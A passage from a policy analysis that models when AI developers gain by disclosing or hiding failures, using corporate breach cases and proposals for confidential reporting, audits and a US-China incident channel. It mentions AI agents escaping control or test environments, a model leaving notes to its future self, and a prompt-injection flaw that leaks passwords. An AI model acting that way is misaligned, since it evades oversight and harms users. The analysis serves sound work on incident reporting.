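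His crimes depended on an open federal investigation he could obstruct and human hackers whose felony he could conceal, and many AI failures would involve neither. The Ninth Circuit also did not decide whether a person with no duty to disclose can be guilty of obstruction for staying silent, because Uber clearly had one. If a small lab's agent misbehaves on the lab's own computers, and nobody is investigating the lab, its managers could probably stay silent without committing either crime. Lying to a regulator, as Cruise did, would be much riskier.

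### A flaw with no known victims

Google's experience is closer to that of a lab with a bad test result. In March 2018 it found a flaw in its social network, Google+, that had exposed private details from up to 500,000 accounts. Google found no evidence that anyone had misused the details and didn't announce the flaw. In October The Wall Street Journal revealed the flaw, along with an internal memo warning that disclosure would attract regulators and comparisons with Facebook's recent privacy scandal.

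The memo is unusually direct evidence that a company expected to be penalized for disclosure and kept quiet. Because the company was one of the world's largest, the memo is also evidence against the idea that mainly small companies stay quiet out of such fear.

Shareholders sued Alphabet for concealing the flaw, and in 2022 the Supreme Court refused to block the suit (Reuters, *U.S. Supreme Court spurns Google bid to avoid shareholder lawsuit*, 2022). Alphabet settled in 2024 for $350 million, about ten hours of its revenue. Almost all of that counts toward H, since the shareholders sued over the concealment. The press and the public reacted mildly by comparison when OpenAI's wiki incident came out, and the immediate result was criticism and a promise to disclose more.

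### Penalties for telling investors too little

In 2020 hackers hid malicious code in a SolarWinds software update and used it to enter customers' systems. In October 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, fined four of the affected companies, saying they had played down the breaches in their reports to investors.

| Company | What it told investors | Fine |
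|---|---|---|
| Unisys | Hackers might break in, although they already had | $4 million |
| Check Point | General warnings about hacking | $995,000 |
| Avaya | Hackers had read some emails, but not that they had also reached shared files | $1 million |
| Mimecast | Hackers had broken in, but not how much they had taken | $990,000 |

Cleary Gottlieb's *SEC Charges Four Companies With Misleading Cyber Disclosures* explains that the SEC accused all four of negligence, not deliberate fraud. Avaya and Mimecast had each admitted a breach, yet they paid about as much as Check Point, which had given only general warnings. A company that isn't ready to tell investors everything could conclude that it would gain nothing by telling them part of it.

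These cases doubled the number of cases the SEC had brought against listed companies over cybersecurity disclosures, according to Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Files Actions Against 4 Public Companies for Negligent Cybersecurity Disclosures* (2024). A company that hid a breach therefore ran very little risk of an SEC fine, even if the breach later came out.

The risk has probably fallen since then. Two of the five commissioners objected to the October penalties. The SEC fined two more companies, Flagstar and Ashford, before the change of administration in January 2025, but seems to have brought few if any similar cases afterwards. A judge had already dismissed most of the SEC's claims against SolarWinds itself, and the SEC dropped the rest in November 2025.

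A developer can't know how strict the authorities will be when a secret comes out. A company that hid a breach in 2024 for fear of lawsuits might have faced a large fine if someone had exposed it that autumn, but no fine if the exposure had come a year later. The developer therefore has to estimate H by guessing at future politics, while most of D arrives within weeks.

### What the stock market adds

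Amir, Levi and Livne (2018), in *Do firms underreport information on cyber-attacks?*, compared hidden and disclosed breaches more systematically. They collected 276 cyberattacks on listed American companies between 2010 and 2015 and sorted them into three groups:

- In 143 cases the company disclosed the attack before an outsider discovered it, or at the same time.
- In 47 cases the company had known for at least two days and said nothing, and then an outsider discovered the attack. They counted these as hidden.
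- In 86 cases an outsider revealed the attack and the company dismissed it as minor.

Researchers could identify the hidden attacks because companies often admit, once exposed, when they first learned of an attack. Adjusted for movements in the wider market, the value of companies that disclosed an attack fell by an average of 0.72% over the following month, which could easily be chance. The value of companies that had hidden one fell by 3.56%.

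Telang and Wattal had found no such gap for software flaws, perhaps because many of the vendors hadn't known about the flaws. Amir and colleagues, by contrast, counted an attack as hidden only if the company knew about it.

If 0.72% and 3.56% were D and H for the same breach, disclosing would be cheaper whenever p was above 20%. But the companies estimated that the hidden breaches did more damage, worth 1.8% of market value compared with 0.6% for disclosed ones, though only 32 companies in the two groups gave an estimate. If the extra damage explained the whole gap in share-price losses, investors didn't punish the hiding. D would then equal H, as it seemed to for software flaws, and hiding would usually be cheaper.

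Amir and colleagues tried to separate the two effects. When they controlled for reported damage, hiding still seemed to cost a company about 2% in the first few days, but this estimate is based on 38 cases. They also compared companies incorporated in states with strict and lax disclosure laws. Companies hid 12% of attacks in the strict states and 19% elsewhere, and this comparison no longer showed a penalty for hiding. This test is weak because disclosure laws usually depend on where a company's customers live, not on where it is incorporated. The estimated effect also changed from strongly positive over a few days to negative over a month.

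Another result is more useful to a developer that is already hiding something, because it suggests that disclosing late hurts a company's share price much less than getting caught. Twenty companies waited at least two weeks before disclosing an attack themselves, and investors didn't treat them noticeably worse than companies that had disclosed sooner. But when outsiders discovered an attack that a company had known about for more than two weeks, its shares fell by 4.8%.

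The study is best known for its estimate that managers disclose an attack only when investors already think there is a 40% chance of one. This figure, which is different from p, comes from Dye's model. In that model, investors mark down a silent company according to how likely they think it is to be hiding something, and they never discover what it hid. A manager discloses any attack that would reduce the company's value by less than this markdown. If the losses from disclosed attacks are spread evenly between zero and the markdown, the markdown is twice their average, or 1.44%. Dividing this by the average loss from a hidden attack, 3.56%, gives 40%. Other reasonable assumptions give 20% to 69%.

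### The failures nobody discovered

All of these estimates leave out the companies that hid a failure and were never caught. Suppose 100 companies each hide a failure, H is 60, and outsiders discover ten of the failures. The 100 companies lose an average of 6 each. Researchers can see only the ten that were caught, so they will find an average loss of 60 and may conclude that hiding is foolish.

The ten are also probably not typical. A theft that affects millions of customers is harder to keep quiet than one that affects a few, so the discovered failures are probably worse than the rest and have a higher H. But they could be milder, with a lower H, if companies try hardest to hide their worst failures and usually succeed.

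Amir and colleagues roughly estimated what share of breaches become known. They compared their list with totals from security firms that investigate breaches for clients without naming those clients. Their list included about 38% of the breaches in the information industry, roughly eight times the average rate, which implies an average of about 5%. The true figure may be higher, because the totals included private companies and their list didn't.

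If the chance of being caught (p) were 5%, the expected loss from hiding a breach would be 0.18% of the company's value (5% of 3.56%), compared with 0.72% for disclosing it. Hiding would still be cheaper if p were three times as high. *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (2018), a summary of the study on CLS Blue Sky Blog, suggests that companies keep quiet mainly to avoid the lawsuits that almost automatically follow disclosure.

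### Do small companies escape notice more often?

The companies that hid attacks were smaller than those that disclosed them, with a median value of $5.9 billion against $12.9 billion, and had fewer financial analysts following them, an average of 10 against 14. Neither size nor the number of analysts clearly mattered once Amir and colleagues accounted for other characteristics, though the raw differences fit the idea that companies hide more when fewer people are watching. Weak financial controls were a better predictor of hiding.

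The study can't settle the question for AI, because a company worth $5.9 billion isn't a small lab. It may also understate the effect of size. If outsiders rarely examine small companies, most of the attacks those companies hid are missing from the data.

Ownership may matter as well as size. Companies whose top executives held a lot of shares and options relative to their salaries hid 33% of attacks, compared with 23% at other companies, and the attacks they hid tended to be more severe. The founders of a small AI lab often own much of it, so they have an especially strong personal reason to protect its value.

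### Companies with little left to lose

A lab close to bankruptcy has too little money for larger fines to matter, and it also has less time in which to get caught. With the earlier 5% monthly chance of discovery, a lab that expects to survive for three years has an 84% chance of being caught (p), but one with six months of money has only a 26% chance. If D is 20 and H is 60, the expected penalty for hiding is about 50 for the first lab, which discloses, and about 16 for the second, which hides. Uber kept its secret for more than a year, long enough for the second lab to have found a buyer or closed.

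None of these cases tests this directly. Uber and Google were rich, Cruise had GM's financial backing, and in Amir and colleagues' study, the companies that hid attacks were about as profitable as those that disclosed them.

Penalties for individuals are the most plausible deterrent, because they still apply after the company is gone. Four years after the blood-testing start-up Theranos dissolved, its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, was sentenced to more than 11 years in prison for deceiving investors about how well its tests worked. Prosecutors could use the same law against the founder of a failing AI lab who raised money while hiding a serious failure. But the threat of prison didn't deter Holmes, and it wouldn't apply to a founder who had no investors or regulators to deceive.

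## Which reporting rules would make disclosure the cheaper choice?

No single rule would make every developer better off disclosing, because developers stay silent for different reasons. A lab that fears bad publicity may be willing to report in confidence, but a lab that doesn't expect anyone to find out has little reason to report. A confidential channel would therefore work best combined with lighter treatment for developers that use it and independent checks that make failures harder to hide. Nobody seems to have tried this combination on AI developers.

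In a 2023 survey of experts, 96% of the 51 respondents agreed that leading labs should report accidents and near misses to governments and to one another, according to a collection of proposals by Stein-Perlman, Lodemann and colleagues. But the developer that reports suffers most of the harm, such as bad publicity, while everyone who learns from the report benefits.

The table shows what each proposal would mainly do to the disclosure penalty (D), the concealment penalty (H) and the discovery probability (p).

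| Proposal | Main effect | Who would feel it most |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential reports | Lowers D | Developers with failures that outsiders can't see |
| Lighter penalties for prompt reports | Lowers D | Large developers, which face most of the fines and lawsuits |
| Penalties for silence | Raises H | Developers that can afford to pay |
| Independent audits | Raises p | Any lab with incidents on its own computers |
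| Protected outside testing | Raises p, and sometimes H | Developers of closed models |
| Help with detection | Gives developers more failures to report | Small labs |
| The same tests and naming rules for every country | Lowers D | Chinese developers |

### Confidential reports

In 2023 Kris Shrishak proposed a confidential database of AI near misses. Stein-Perlman and colleagues quote its main features. Reporting would be voluntary and easy, and a trusted third party, not a regulator, would run the database and remove names. Developers would get limited immunity from fines and proof of submission that they could show if a serious incident happened later. The design closely resembles NASA's reporting system for pilots.

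Proof of submission may matter as much as confidentiality, because a failure can still come out after a developer has reported it in confidence. In the earlier example, the small lab loses 60 (H) if a hidden failure comes out, which has a probability of 0.3 (p), so hiding it has an expected loss of 18. Suppose a confidential report adds a loss of 3 from staff time and the risk of a leak. If everyone would treat the lab as though it had told nobody when the failure came out, reporting has an expected loss of 3 + 18 = 21, so the lab hides the failure. If the lab can prove that it reported, and therefore loses 40 instead of 60, reporting has an expected loss of 3 + 0.3 × 40 = 15, so the lab reports.

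With these figures, the scheme works only if p is above 15%. Below that, the lab is so unlikely to need its proof of submission that hiding the failure is still cheaper.

The lab might also prefer not to test its model, since honest ignorance of a flaw had an expected cost of only 9 in the earlier example. Testing and reporting would cost less than that only if the lab's loss after exposure fell below 20. Courts and customers would have to treat a lab that found and reported a flaw more leniently than one that never looked. A regulator can promise that leniency in its own fines, but it can't make customers show it.

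The Frontier Model Forum warns that companies will limit what they share if sharing triggers a legal duty to report. Its members share information about flaws, threats to their models, and dangerous capabilities, which recipients may use only for listed safety purposes. The Forum says the first year led to concrete improvements at its member companies, but it doesn't describe any. An independent body could also take reports from small labs, and no developer would have to confide in its rivals.

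Hochberg (2026), in *Fixed or just hidden?*, recommends that developers report their incidents to an independent body, along with the fixes they applied and independent checks of whether the fixes worked. The body could then tell a small lab which fixes had worked elsewhere. That would give the lab a reason to take part even if it didn't fear punishment.

### Lighter penalties for prompt reports

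A regulator could waive or reduce fines for developers that report quickly. This would change very little under the three American state laws, because they don't fine anyone for reporting.

A more useful protection would stop prosecutors and plaintiffs from using the report itself as evidence, but let them prove the same facts in other ways. American hospitals have similar protection for much of what they send to outside safety organisations. It would address the problem OpenAI faced when California cited the company's October and November reports in a lawsuit.

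This protection would probably be less useful to a small lab that mainly fears losing customers. Suppose lawsuits account for 5 of the lab's D of 40, and lost customers and investors account for the other 35. Removing the legal risk would lower D only to 35, which is still almost twice the expected cost of hiding.

Since developers need a bigger penalty reduction to disclose failures that outsiders are less likely to discover, a regulator could offer the largest reductions for failures that left no trace outside the company, such as the notes that an OpenAI model wrote to its future self. The reduction should also expire soon after the developer finds the failure. Otherwise the developer can wait to see whether anyone else notices.

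### Penalties for silence

Larger fines for hiding failures would raise H. With a D of 40 and a p of 0.3, the small lab would disclose only if H exceeded 133, more than twice its original level. Such a fine would have no effect on a lab that couldn't pay it, and it could encourage other labs to stop testing.

Developers also need to know what they must report. The Frontier Model Forum wants narrow definitions, because vague definitions lead companies to report different things, and broad ones can bring in so many trivial reports that serious ones are hard to find. It also objects to deadlines so short that a company would have to explain an incident before it had finished investigating. A law can meet that objection by requiring a brief notice first and a full report later.

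The Forum thinks that voluntary sharing suits near misses better than compulsory reporting. This view serves its members' interests, because under a voluntary scheme a developer could hide its near misses without breaking the law.

Governments could make near-miss reports compulsory but confidential, much as Denmark did for air traffic controllers. That would raise the penalty for hiding a near miss without adding much to the penalty for reporting one.

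Penalties for silence also depend on proof that the developer knew about the failure. EU law requires providers of high-risk AI systems to keep logs for at least six months. *Beyond Predictable Paths* warns that this period may end before anyone notices a slow-building attack. Keeping logs longer would make a cover-up easier to prove. Software creates the logs automatically, so a company can't avoid them by telling its staff not to write anything down.

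### Independent audits

An auditor with access to a developer's records and staff could find failures that outsiders would miss. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of audit. At the lowest, which it describes as the best of current practice, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides. At the second, the auditor has more access to confidential information and examines the whole company, including models it uses only internally. At the highest, auditors could rule out serious deception, but the top two levels aren't yet feasible.

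Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for frontier developers in general, and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced. A company determined to hide a failure could probably get through a first-level audit, so it might raise p only slightly.

Audits and lower disclosure penalties can work together even when neither is enough alone. Suppose an audit has a 50% chance of finding the small lab's failure, and the failure has a separate 30% chance of coming out some other way. The total p is then 1 − (0.5 × 0.7), or 65%, and the expected cost of hiding rises from 18 to 39.

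| Change | D | Expected cost of hiding | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 18 | Hide |
| Lower D only | 20 | 18 | Hide |
| Audit only | 40 | 39 | Hide |
| Both | 20 | 39 | Disclose |

Most developers would pay for their own audits, which gives auditors a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors disclose their financial ties and that staff wait before moving between auditors and AI companies. They also want a nonprofit to supervise the auditors, modelled on the body that oversees the accountants of listed American companies. Auditors would publish a summary and give the full report to the company's board and sometimes to regulators.

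They also recommend an extra review after a serious incident. If the review happens only when the developer reports the incident, its cost becomes part of D and discourages reporting. A fairer rule would require the same review no matter who reveals the incident, and pay for it from a fund that all developers pay into.

Many small labs would fall outside the scheme, because Brundage and colleagues define frontier systems as those no more than a year behind the best. The leading Chinese open-weight models would qualify.

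### Protected outside testing

Researchers who break a developer's terms of use to test a closed model risk losing their accounts or facing legal action. In March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for protection. Brundage and colleagues support safe harbours for people who test or audit in good faith and follow accepted practices.

This protection would raise p mostly for closed models, so it would narrow the difference in scrutiny between closed and open-weight models. It wouldn't reveal incidents inside the laboratories that develop either kind.

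Outsiders also need somewhere to send what they find. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 existing systems for reporting flaws or incidents. Only three let people report anonymously. The systems required answers to between four and about 20 questions, and recipients rarely passed reports on to others. A researcher who finds a flaw that affects several companies' models may have to fill in a different form for each company.

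The researchers consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations and built a shared form with six compulsory questions. The person reporting can send one copy to several developers, security organisations and public databases at once. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Hugging Face took part in developing the form.

The shared form could raise H as well as p. Once a security organisation holds a dated copy of a report, the developer can't easily claim later that nobody told it about the flaw. For open-weight models, a single report can also reach other companies that have built products on the same model.

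### Help for small labs

A small lab can't disclose failures it doesn't detect. Governments could offer free tests and monitoring software, and the Frontier Model Forum plans to distribute safety tools beyond its members.

But a lab that would rather not know about its flaws might refuse free tests. The tests would therefore work better if the lab could report the results confidentially and get credit for doing so.

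Publishing the share of activity that each developer monitors would reduce surveillance bias. The two labs in the earlier example monitored 60% and 10% of their agents' activity, and dividing each lab's failure count by that share gives about 100 failures for both.

### The same tests for every country's models

CAISI, the US government's testing body, could give every developer the same amount of time to fix flaws before it publishes them, and name either all the models in a comparison or none. It could also test every model with and without its developer's filters when it has the access to do so.

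Such rules would lower D for a Chinese lab that wanted to report a flaw to CAISI but expected worse treatment than an American lab. They wouldn't remove trade restrictions or bans on Chinese apps. An open-weight developer would also gain less from the extra time, because it can't fix copies people have already downloaded.

The US and China plan to exchange good practices for testing advanced models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). This exchange might eventually lead to common tests, but neither government has promised to treat the other's companies like its own.

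### The US-China channel

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to create a channel for AI incidents when they met in Washington in September 2026. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments confirming it in similar words. The White House refers to "SI incidents", short for super intelligence, Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese government refers to "AI incidents". The two countries also agreed to hold regular talks about the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round due in November.

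Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the US-China channel would let either government quickly warn the other about a serious incident involving its own models. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that the governments haven't said who will staff it, what counts as a reportable incident, or what should happen after a warning. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, warned that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

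It is unclear whether the channel was working by late November. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen that month and agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). On 24 November, Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (财新网, 2026) still described the next round of talks as due that month.

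The channel connects governments, so a developer's failure reaches it only if the developer's own government finds out. Beijing could use it to warn Washington about an unpublished flaw that Chinese rules forbid a company to describe to most foreign organisations. But it could raise D. If Moonshot told Beijing about an escaped model and Beijing told Washington, American officials could use the warning to argue for a ban. When Bessent described the Shenzhen agreement, he also called Chinese models "dangerous" and said people were using them in cyberattacks. A promise not to use warnings as grounds for sanctions would reduce this risk, but neither government seems to have made one.

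Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, points out that a channel is useless if nobody answers. Beijing declined a Pentagon call on a crisis line during the 2023 dispute over a Chinese balloon above the United States. The new channel is also used only after something has gone wrong, so Thorbecke would like companies and researchers to exchange information directly. These exchanges could cover near misses too minor for a government warning, though Chinese secrecy rules and American trade restrictions would make them difficult.

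### Objections to protecting reports

Critics can object that protection shields negligence, since a careless developer could report every failure and carry on as before. Supporters can reply that the law should protect only the report, so victims could still sue over the conduct and regulators could still investigate it. The protection could also exclude crimes, deliberate harm and any failure that injured someone, as NASA's system excludes crimes and accidents.

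This reply doesn't remove the problem, because a report is sometimes the only proof. California learned that OpenAI had lost control of its agents more than 80 times because OpenAI told the state. If OpenAI had told a confidential body instead, the state might never have found out. Protection is worth that risk only if developers would otherwise keep such failures secret, and nobody has measured how often they would.

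Victims and the public may also have a right to know, whatever the effect on developers' incentives. Before protecting a developer, a scheme could require it to tell anyone whose data or computers the failure affected. The scheme could also limit how long a report stays secret. These conditions would bring back part of D, so the scheme would encourage disclosure most when a failure had no victims.

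Removing names from incident reports may not hide the source when only a few companies could have filed them. If the Frontier Model Forum's six members were the only companies reporting, a reader would start with a one-in-six chance of guessing the source, and any technical detail would improve the odds. The body that receives the confidential reports could wait several months, combine similar incidents, and publish the lessons without describing what happened in each case. Anonymity would probably work better for small labs, because there are many more of them.

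Bodies that collect confidential reports can also leak them. The experts consulted for *Beyond Predictable Paths* warned that incident reports could expose sensitive data and that attackers might target the reporting systems themselves. A database of unfixed flaws would be valuable to criminals and foreign governments. A reporting body could reduce this risk by deleting technical details once developers had fixed a flaw.

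The last objection is that relief for small developers rewards carelessness. Suppose a serious failure would cost a lab 40. Monitoring costs 5 and cuts the chance of that failure from 25% to 5%.

| Rule | Expected cost without monitoring | Expected cost with monitoring | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No relief | 10 | 7 | Monitor |
| Relief halves the loss for every small lab | 5 | 6 | Don't monitor |
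| Relief halves the loss only for labs that monitor | 10 | 6 | Monitor |

The objection therefore holds for relief based only on a lab's size. Basing relief on what the lab did avoids the problem, as long as the lab can afford the monitoring, which is another reason to give small labs free tools as well as exemptions.

### A small open-weight lab finds a flaw

A hypothetical California lab with 12 employees publishes a model trained with 10²⁴ operations. Six weeks later, an engineer discovers that hidden text on a web page can make the model send a user's passwords to an attacker. People have downloaded the model 40,000 times, and the lab knows of no victims.

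Under present rules, the lab probably doesn't have to report the flaw as an AI incident. Its model is far below California's computing threshold and also below the European one, though the European Commission could still designate it as a systemic risk. Data breach laws might apply if someone had stolen passwords through the lab's own service. A Chinese lab might have to report the flaw to its government within two days if the model counted as a network product.

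The California lab can disclose the flaw when it releases a corrected model, and risk a lawsuit and attacks on the old copies. Or it can release the corrected model as an ordinary update without mentioning the flaw. Many users would then keep the old version because they had no particular reason to switch.

Suppose the penalty for disclosing a flaw (D) is 40, the penalty for hiding a flaw that outsiders later find (H) is 60, and outsiders have a 5% chance of finding it each month. If the lab has enough money for one year, the chance that they find it in that time (p) is 46%. The expected penalty for hiding the flaw is then about 28, which is less than the 40 for disclosing it, so the lab hides it.

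A confidential scheme could work as follows:

1. The lab sends a short report within three days and receives a dated proof of submission.
2. The confidential body checks whether other models have the same flaw. It warns Hugging Face and companies that have built products on the model.
3. The lab has 45 days to prepare a corrected model, and an outside tester checks it.
4. The lab and the body publish a notice that names the model, tells users to switch, and confirms that the lab reported promptly.
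5. Anyone harmed can still sue, but can't use the confidential report as evidence.

The lab can't stay anonymous, because users need to know which model to replace. But a correction is ready when the news comes out, the report creates less legal risk, and the lab gets public credit for acting quickly. If these advantages cut D from 40 to 25, disclosure becomes cheaper than hiding, but at 30 the lab still hides the flaw. A lab with enough money for three years would disclose under either set of rules, because outsiders would have longer to find the flaw.

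The scheme could lower D much further for an incident that stayed inside the same lab. If an agent escaped its test environment but never reached anyone else's computers, no user would need a warning, and the body could keep the lab's name secret permanently. But outsiders would also be much less likely to discover the incident, so the lab might still have too little reason to report it without an audit.
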